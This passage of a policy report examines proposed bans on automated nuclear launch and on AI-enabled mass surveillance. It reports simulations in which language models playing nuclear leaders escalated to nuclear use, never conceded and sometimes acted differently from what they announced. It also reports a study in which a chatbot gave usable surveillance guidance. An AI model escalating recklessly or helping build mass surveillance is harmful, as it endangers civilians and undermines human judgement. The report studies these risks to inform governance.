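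The argument from vulnerable missiles is also weaker than it looks. Wright calculated in 2015 that if Russia destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. Killing the country's leaders would still be a problem, because somebody has to order the submarines to fire, but the president's successor would have time to do so.

### Do automated threats work better?

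A machine could also make an attacker's threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe when carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made the threat. A leader who has handed the decision to a computer no longer has to be willing to carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

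Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read that it was 2030, that Russia had invaded Estonia, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he had announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning system detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order.

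| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed defying an automated threat, against 10.9% otherwise |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not statistically significant |
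| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would have the final say, and its result was weaker, so part of the first effect may have come from strong wording. There were too few members of parliament to split into groups, so each read both versions. They were more inclined to back down from the automated threat, although they did not think it was more likely to end in a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have found it easier to explain to voters why they had given in.

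The effects are real but modest. In the first experiment, 42 to 47% of participants still supported defying Putin, depending on the version. Real governments would also have to wonder whether the system was switched on, a doubt the experiment removed. The public in the first experiment rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely with automation, and a leader considering such a system might share that worry. The members of parliament, however, saw no significant difference.

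These findings give an aggressive government a reason to automate, so a ban would have something to prevent. But they also support Lowther and McGiffin's case for automation, since a threat that deters NATO from defending Estonia could equally deter an enemy from attacking Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter a "fundamentally defensive" system and worry more about offensive ones. However, both kinds could use the same hardware, so a treaty that allowed automation for defence would also allow it for blackmail.

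### Would any leader hand over the decision?

Many specialists think the ban would forbid something that nobody plans. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that Biden and Xi agreed easily in 2024 because neither would ever have considered doing so. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests by China's armed forces for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Lin writes that there is no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States rule it out, Pentagon officials replied, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?"

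This describes well how leaders think in ordinary times, but it is less convincing about a leader who expects to be dead in ten minutes. Soviet leaders guarded their power carefully, yet they built Perimeter. North Korea has written an automatic strike into law. A president using Lowther and McGiffin's system might not feel he had given anything up, since the machine would be carrying out his own earlier choices.

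The ban would change little at present, but it might matter later, when decision times are shorter or a rival has automated. A state that has no plans to automate loses almost nothing by promising not to, and that promise is easier to get before armed forces and contractors have a system to defend. Depp and Scharre argued similarly in War on the Rocks in 2024, urging Washington to seek broad agreement while the use of AI was still at an early stage. McGuire said he would be comfortable, for now, with a bright line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which he thought might add little military value.

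A ban on automated launch would have most of its effect in peacetime, during the years when a system is being built and lawyers, legislators and officers can still object. A frightened leader could ignore the ban in a crisis but could not quickly build an automated launch system. NORAD's computers of 1979 had been on order, in one form or another, since 1968. The ban would offer less protection as states automate the steps around the decision. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, a single switch changes the system from manual mode, which a rule of human authorisation would permit, to automatic mode, which it would forbid.

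The effect of a ban also depends heavily on whether it covers retaliation. McGuire and his fellow guest, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi, both insist that a human make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but McGuire expects that "all bets are off" once weapons are flying in either direction. Perimeter and the American proposals are both retaliatory systems. A treaty with an exception for a country already under attack would not cover the only kind of automated launch that anyone has built or publicly argued for, and it would rely on the warning system to detect when the attack had begun.

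Some states would also lose more than others by signing. The United States can give up automatic retaliation because its submarines would survive a first strike. A state with a few dozen missiles, no submarines at sea and one capital city has more reason to want automatic retaliation.

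## Is a human decision enough if AI shapes what the human sees?

A president who orders a launch because of a false warning has still authorised it, so a nuclear war begun by mistake could comply with a rule of human authorisation. The human decision is a safeguard, but it protects less as software does more of the work that leads up to it. It is hard to say how much less, because experiments on people and on AI models have each tested only part of the problem.

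Jack Shanahan, a retired US general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind a nuclear decision. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than having direct authority over the weapons.

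### What software does at each step

It is unclear how much AI is already in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into them, though he thought indirect use almost certain. Six months later the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes this as a sign of how fast things are moving, but the commander was talking about analysing "vast data streams", which need not include missile warnings. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, found no explicit American decision to put AI at the critical points of the system. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer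 to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh 2025), Jon Wolfsthal, also of the federation, said the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on the question either way.

American early-warning satellites have detected missile plumes automatically since the 1970s, and engineers now hope that AI will be better at telling a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Hays argues that clearer data could leave more time for the conference calls and let more people join them. But such software learns from examples, and nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to train it on test launches and simulations, so they would be partly guessing how it would behave in a crisis. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the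 Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the software could report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is.

Data fusion combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. The Pentagon is building tools of this kind for conventional forces, and Hays considers them directly relevant to nuclear ones. An officer can grasp a crisis faster from one picture than from six screens, but fusion can also hide disagreement between sources. Officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely because one source showed missiles and another did not, and a single probability of attack might hide such a disagreement. Shanahan adds that an error can spread from one system to the next, and that leaders may not know AI was involved, for instance if an analyst in another agency used a chatbot to draft part of an assessment.

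AI would change option planning more. At present, a president chooses from a limited set of attack plans that officers prepared in advance. AI could help draft new plans during a crisis and simulate how the enemy might react, though Hays describes this as a possibility, not current practice. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders under pressure will get a list of options that leaves out creative human solutions. A president shown three possible strikes may not consider phoning the other side.

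After the president has decided, AI could route a launch order around jammed or damaged links, or spot a forged order. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally cut key people out of the conversation, even though AI's role after the decision looks like the safest of the four. Software tuned for speed could also erode deliberate delays in the American system, such as electronic locks on the weapons.

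AI can speed up all four steps, which makes the process harder to interrupt. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can question a computer's assessment in that time, yet a government in that position has a strong incentive to buy faster computers.

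### Do people check what a machine tells them?

Critics of the narrow rule rely heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. An AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own. Sometimes they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and sometimes that it was still being tested.

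People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among those who knew most.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. A statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice put the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

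Military training, or the kind of person who seeks it, seems to help in catching wrong recommendations. The cadets still accepted about one in twelve, even though they could check the answer against a guide, which a president does not have for a missile warning.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Officers would hear the same reassurance about any software in a nuclear warning system. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be least likely to question a warning system with a long record of accuracy.

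None of this shows how often people would wrongly follow a machine in a nuclear crisis. The experiment tested cadets in their early twenties, not generals, and it did not test the opposite failure, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Evidence from real wars is thin and contested. Press reports claimed that Israeli officers in Gaza simply approved the targets produced by a program called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports that the officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

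People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Hays cites the same disaster as a warning against automated speed. Whichever reading is right, a rule that led officers to distrust software would cause other errors. In the experiment, both cadets and members of the public failed to take correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some may have been sure of their first answer.

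### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The advice might be bad, even if people weigh it carefully. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, without revealing the change to the rival.

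| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so the last column represents three cases. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the accident rule turned an already extreme choice into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but these include alerts and threats, so the figure does not show how often they used the weapons.

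The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Earlier and simpler studies had similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

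These percentages are poor estimates of how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne's models played leaders rather than advisers, and no person could overrule them. Their instructions described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk, and every game had a winner, which may have rewarded aggression. Payne also concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

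Models' sensitivity to framing probably carries over to real crises. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may give very different advice when the prompt contains one, and a president facing a missile warning always has a deadline. Neither Payne nor Kahn and colleagues tested a person working with a language model, so it is unknown how often a leader would accept a reckless recommendation.

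### The case for more AI advice

Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, thinks critics are wrong to compare AI with several days of deliberation among many experienced advisers, which a president in a missile-warning crisis will never have. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) accepts that overwhelmed people may end up approving whatever AI recommends. But he points out that the president already has only a few minutes and a limited set of options. If the president wants to spare certain targets and add others, officers can do little to help in that time. Software might be able to work out the new plan and estimate how many civilians it would kill, which would leave the president more room for moral judgement than he has now.

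This argument is good for a real attack but weaker for a false alarm, when the best choice is to do nothing and a better range of strikes doesn't help. Having those options might even do harm, since a president who would never order a massive retaliation on an uncertain warning could be tempted by a small, carefully calculated strike.

Ford also doubts that anyone can automate deterrence or escalation control, because both depend on leaders' fears and values. That suggests treating software that estimates fallout differently from software that predicts how a frightened adversary will respond, as Payne's models had to. In peacetime, experts can check fallout estimates against known physics, but they have no such check for predictions of an adversary's response. Ford worries more about conventional war, in which AI might recommend striking a command post without accounting for the post's additional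 role in controlling nuclear forces.

AI Frontiers objects that political leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. This is probably true when they have a judgement of their own, such as about whom to appoint to a court, but a president who has just woken up has no independent view of whether missiles are over the Atlantic.

### One false alarm under three rules

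Drafters of a nuclear rule could choose among three broad wordings.

| Wording | What the state promises | Nearest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorisation only | A person gives the launch order | US-China statement of 2024 |
| Human control of every critical step | People also take part in warning, advice and execution | American, British and French text of 2022 |
| Authorisation plus limits on AI | A person gives the order, and the state keeps AI out of certain tasks in warning and advice | Kimball's "firebreak" proposals |

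Suppose that at three in the morning a satellite falsely registers sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Warning software combines the reading with an intelligence report of submarines leaving port and estimates a 94% chance of an attack. The radars have detected nothing, but the software discounts this because the missiles would still be below the horizon. Planning software proposes three retaliatory strikes, and the president has six minutes to decide.

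A rule that requires only human authorisation would permit all of this. The state could have replaced its duty officers with the software, and the president might never hear that the radars were blank. If the president picks one of the strikes, the state has still complied with the rule, because a person ordered it.

Requiring human control of every critical step would put an officer between the software and the president, since judging whether an attack is real is surely a critical step. The officer might ask about the radars, but one who just glances at the 94% and presses "confirm" has arguably exercised control too. If officers resisted wrong advice as well as the cadets did, they would stop most such alarms, but people who believe they may have minutes to live may not resist it as well.

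The third wording depends on which limits the drafters choose. Kimball wants automated barriers, or firebreaks, that stop a command system from escalating without human approval. He would keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, in war plans or during a war. He also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of experts.

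Kimball's two technical limits would help only partly in this false alarm. The disconnection would make no difference, because the president gives the order. The targeting ban would remove the three proposed strikes but leave the false warning and the older plans that officers had prepared.

A rule covering the warning itself would help more. States could promise that the president always hears the satellite and radar readings separately, from a person, before seeing any combined assessment. If the radars had detected nothing, the president would know and would have a reason to wait. Hays makes a similar proposal, asking for warning systems that preserve corroboration from independent sensors.

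In a real attack, the promised separate readings might use up a minute that the president needed, which would matter most to a state that fears a surprise strike. A targeting ban has a larger drawback, because it gives up the benefit that Ford describes. The best agreement is probably the narrow rule plus the promise of separate readings, with planning software left for later talks. Longer decision times would help under any wording. In another declaration, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates call for them alongside human control.

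In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) prefer an agreement that limits the risk of accidental launch to one that prescribes a role for humans. They borrow the idea from nuclear power, where American regulators set a maximum frequency for large radioactive releases. For nuclear command systems they suggest, as an example, keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. To estimate this risk, engineers would trace each path from an error to a launch and multiply the chances that each safeguard along it fails.

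Suppose, using invented figures, that software reports a false attack once every ten years, backup systems miss one in 100 of these errors, and people miss one in ten of the errors that the backup systems miss. The risk that a false report goes undetected is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 a year. This is a thousand times the limit of one in 10 million.

The figure for human error is the weak point. Officers are probably most likely to miss an error when the software looks most certain, and no experiment has measured how often they would miss one in a nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. But a treaty limit that nobody can calculate would be even easier to evade than a requirement for "meaningful human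 control".

A rule that covers only NC3 would also miss AI that influences the decision from outside it. In the false alarm above, the intelligence report about submarines could have come from an agency with no nuclear role, whose analysts used a language model to summarise intercepted messages. Shanahan proposes that American security leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give the officers on the call a reason to ask for the original messages, though it would not correct a bad summary.

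## What does AI change about mass surveillance, and why seek a treaty?

AI removes most of the labour from surveillance. For decades, governments have been able to collect data on whole populations, but they could never employ enough people to watch all the footage and read all the messages. The case for a treaty is less straightforward, because the harm is mostly domestic.

### The labour of watching

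East Germany went further than almost any other state in using people to carry out mass surveillance. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informers for a population of some 16 million, but still could not follow most people most of the time.

Computers later made data cheap to collect but no easier to understand. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) struggled to justify its mass collection after Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. The collection had cost billions of dollars, and the only result the agency could show Congress was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball, who reported on the Snowden files for the Guardian, thinks the agency had collected far more than it could analyse. Similarly, hardly anybody watches what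 London's cameras record.

Face recognition removes the need for people to watch surveillance video. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares the faces in a video with those on a watchlist and raises an alert when two lists differ by less than a set threshold. A looser threshold flags more suspects but also more innocent people. The software can also search old footage, so police with one photograph of a person can find the cameras that person has passed.

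AI also makes it easier to join databases. A camera records a number plate, a phone company records a handset and a shop records a bank card. A detective could work out in a few days that all three belonged to one suspect, but software can do this for everybody, even when names are misspelt or dates are missing. Anthropic points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of somebody's life.

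Language models can do reading that surveillance once needed people to do. A keyword search for "strike" also returns bowling scores and baseball reports, but a model can pick out the people planning to stop work and those persuading others to join them. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. The campaign group can't be certain because the agencies do nearly all of this in secret.

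Building such a system also takes less skill than it used to. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave usable guidance for 33 of 55 direct questions about surveillance, asked without tricks to get round its safeguards. One request was for a system to recognise faces on 500 camera feeds at once. Such help probably matters most to a small police force, since a rich government could already hire a contractor.

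### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Suppose a country has 50 million people and each writes 1,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, for a total of 50 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so the government would need about 417,000 people working every day to read it all.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so 50 billion words are about 67 billion tokens. The table uses late-2026 list prices from Google Cloud and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

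| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older model | $0.10 | $6,700 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, without immediate answers | $0.15 | $10,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, standard | $0.30 | $20,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $14,700 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak | $0.44 | $29,300 |

At $20,000 a day, reading everything costs about $7.3 million a year, or 15 cents per person. Having the model write a 20-token verdict on each person every day would add $2,500 a day at Google's standard price. Phone calls cost more to process because Google counts 25 tokens for each second of sound. Ten minutes of calls per person a day would add about $225,000 a day, which is still small for a national intelligence budget.

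These sums leave out the cost of obtaining the messages, which may be much higher. Many messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them, so a government would have to break into the phones or force the companies to change their apps. Cheap models will miss irony and private codes. But a government would not need Google's permission, since it could download an open model and run it on its own computers.

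### What the errors would look like

Suppose the same government wants to find 5,000 people who are planning violence. Its software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be extremely accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real targets | 4,950 | 50 |
| 49,995,000 other people | about 50,000 | about 49,945,000 |

About 91% of the people flagged are innocent, because the innocent outnumber the targets by 10,000 to one. Repeating the test makes this worse. If the software ran every day and its mistakes fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 15 million people at least once in a year (1 − 0.999^365, or 31%). In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and people who make dark jokes.

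Critics of mass surveillance have used this kind of arithmetic for years, but AI weakens the argument somewhat. Human investigators could not look closely at 55,000 people, but a government could use AI to run a second test on all of them for almost nothing. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, only about 50 innocent people and 4,900 real targets would remain. However, two tests based on the same messages would make related mistakes. If one model misclassified a joke, another might well do the same.

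A government that wants to frighten people may not care about the errors. If police question 50,000 innocent people about their messages, millions of others will hear about it and write more carefully.

### Who is using it now

Very different kinds of government have used these tools against protest and dissent. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user who was apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The user wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people by comparing bookings with police records. The proposal does not prove that anyone built the system. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was enforcing its compulsory headscarf rule with drones, an app for reporting car passengers and, at one Tehran university, face recognition.

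Police in India used face recognition to identify people heading to protests and arrested them before they got there, according to *The global net*, a surveillance newsletter (Anna, 2026). French police have used footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to another newsletter, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The French case is easier to defend because rioters have committed crimes, while protesters on their way to a rally usually have not. But the French police could use the same cameras to identify everyone at a peaceful march.

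American agencies rely more on combined data. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writes that the federal government has paid companies such as Palantir and Babel Street to combine personal data in huge databases, and that precise location data has made it easier to track people at protests. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts and is campaigning for a privacy law, but the complaint also comes from the political right. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Flock promised to read number plates but has built a system that can track dissenters.

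### Does surveillance by AI change politics?

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for face recognition, drawn from almost three million government purchases. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

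When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures usually vary), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't control, since some combinations of rain, thunder and visibility make unrest more likely. In a district with an average amount of face recognition, a one-standard-deviation shift towards such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a district with one standard deviation more of the technology, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect on unrest fell by more than half.

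Cameras without face recognition software did nothing to suppress unrest. This fits the idea that police, who could already record, were limited by how much footage they could watch. Police forces that bought face recognition also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, so better-run districts buying more technology does not fully explain the result.

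The evidence for this finding is good but not overwhelming. In the simplest analysis, the main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is significant when the researchers adjust for population. They relied on news reports from China, which censors its press, though they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The data end in 2020, before governments had language models that could read messages well.

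Surveillance can also deter people from reading or saying things even when no one is arrested. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over a 32-month period spanning Snowden's revelations. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the revelations, depending on the measure, and the long-term trend turned downwards. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and 40 other countries before and after the revelations. Searches fell most for terms that people considered both personally embarrassing and likely to interest the government.

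The effect in both studies required only that people had read they might be watched, not that they actually were. News interest in terrorism could also have faded for other reasons, though both studies compared sensitive subjects with less sensitive ones. Neither study involved AI, whose effect could be larger because people can no longer safely assume, as they reasonably could in 2013, that no official would ever have time to read their emails.

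### What governments say in its defence

Police and intelligence agencies argue that these tools catch dangerous people they would otherwise miss. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). His force publishes unusually detailed figures, so Britain is a good place to test the claim.

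| Use of live face recognition | Faces scanned | Result | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 arrests | 10 |
| Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 arrests | 1 |
| London railway trial, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | No arrests directly from the technology | 1 |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 alerts | 0 |

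More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including rape suspects, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force's total has since passed 2,100 arrests, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* mentions a woman in Croydon who had been wanted for over 20 years. These are real benefits, and opponents of the technology should accept that some violent people would still be free without it.

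The claims about crime as a whole are weaker. Police say that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but without a comparison with similar streets that had no cameras, we cannot tell how much of the drop the cameras caused. The force's suggestion that the cameras helped to reduce murders, reported in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, has the same problem. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the railway trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

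False alerts are rare, but eight of the ten in London were for Black people, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but that only partly answers the concern. Even if 40% of the people passing the cameras were Black, a higher share than in any London borough, an unbiased system would produce eight or more false alerts for Black people out of ten only about once in 80 tries. Campaigners also cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

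London's error rate of 0.0003% is far below the 0.1% in the example above because the software only has to check whether a face matches a photograph of someone the police already want. A government that searches messages for future terrorists has no equivalent of that photograph, so London's results are weak evidence about whether that kind of surveillance would work.

The best-known figure on terrorism, the single donation the NSA traced, concerns only one American programme of phone records. In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, studied about 60 cases, many of them secret, and found a proven need for bulk interception, the mass collection of communications, mainly from abroad. About half of the reports by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, used bulk interception. Outsiders cannot check the cases, and the review predates language models,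 which would probably make the same data more useful.

The evidence that face recognition helps find missing people is poor. In 2018 police in Delhi said the software had matched nearly 3,000 missing children in four days, but a year later the Indian government told a court that it was less than 1% accurate.

### Why not leave it to domestic law?

A sceptic could accept all of these harms and still see no need for a treaty. Londoners can sue their police, as campaigners did unsuccessfully over face recognition, and they can vote for a government that would ban the technology. Countries also weigh safety and privacy differently. And a government can stop scanning shoppers on its own, losing nothing if its neighbour carries on. Arms control often requires cooperation because a country that gives up a missile while its rival keeps one may be less safe.

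One reply is that some rights do not depend on where a person lives. Most states have joined a treaty against torture, which also mainly happens inside a country and is carried out by its own officials. Some of these states still torture people, but victims and foreign governments can hold them to a standard they accepted. This answers the claim that domestic harm is no business of other states, but it doesn't show that surveillance belongs in the same category as torture, since police forces cite arrests to justify surveillance and don't defend torture that way.

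A better reply is that states also watch people who cannot vote them out. TRT World's *Licence to abuse?* (2024) reports that since at least 2022, a system called Red Wolf has scanned Palestinians' faces without their consent at Israeli checkpoints in Hebron and compared them with a database that contains only Palestinians. TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, is openly hostile to Israel, but it takes these details from Amnesty International. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) claims that mass surveillance has also supplied data to Israel's systems for choosing targets in Gaza. Marthews and Tucker found some of the largest drops in searches in countries allied with the United States, among people with no say over the NSA.

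Domestic law will rarely protect foreigners from mass surveillance, because legislators have little reason to do so at the expense of their own intelligence services. Anthropic quarrelled with the US Department of War over mass surveillance of Americans, yet it supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. In a treaty, each government could promise not to conduct mass surveillance of the others' populations in return for the same promise. That exchange would be much closer to ordinary arms control than a ban on domestic surveillance would be. Unfortunately, foreign intelligence is also what governments would least like to give up. A ban that covered only domestic surveillance would be easier to sign, but it would not protect foreigners, which is the best reason for having a treaty. It would also let two allies watch each other's citizens and swap the results.

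Campaigners also argue that rulers will not limit their own power. Privacy International found that even when Britain regulates AI, it exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules. In January 2026 the US Department of War asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. But the same rulers would have to sign the treaty and then obey it. An international committee is unlikely to deter a president who ignores the country's own courts. Leaders have less reason to resist the nuclear rule, because they give up no power by promising to keep the launch decision for themselves.

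The argument is stronger for a government that is willing to bind its successors. Police in Croydon delete the images of people who do not match the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. With the same cameras and a small software change, a later government could keep those images and have a record of everyone who passed. If the Chinese results hold elsewhere, keeping them would also make that government harder to protest against. Under a treaty, it would first have to withdraw publicly or break an international promise, which would give opponents some warning while they could still organise.

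## What does international law already forbid, and how could a surveillance ban be worded?

International law already forbids arbitrary surveillance, but no worldwide treaty specifically forbids AI-enabled mass surveillance. European governments have drafted two legal texts about AI, the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention. Both leave out national security, which is the usual justification for the largest surveillance programmes.

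| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Who is bound | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 17 (1966) | Forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy | More than 170 states | No exclusion, but a state can argue that a threat makes its surveillance reasonable |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 (1950) | Interference with private life must be lawful and necessary | 46 states | A reason that judges weigh |
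| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | AI should not serve mass surveillance | Nobody | No exception |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | Forbids listed uses, including most live face recognition by police | 27 EU states and companies operating there | Excluded |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | General duties to protect privacy and assess risks | Nobody until it enters into force | Parties need not apply it |

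### The right to privacy

Under Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, "no one shall be subjected to arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy". A government can make surveillance lawful by passing a law that permits it, but the surveillance must also not be arbitrary. The UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of experts that monitors the covenant, concluded in 1988 that even interference authorised by law must be reasonable in the circumstances.

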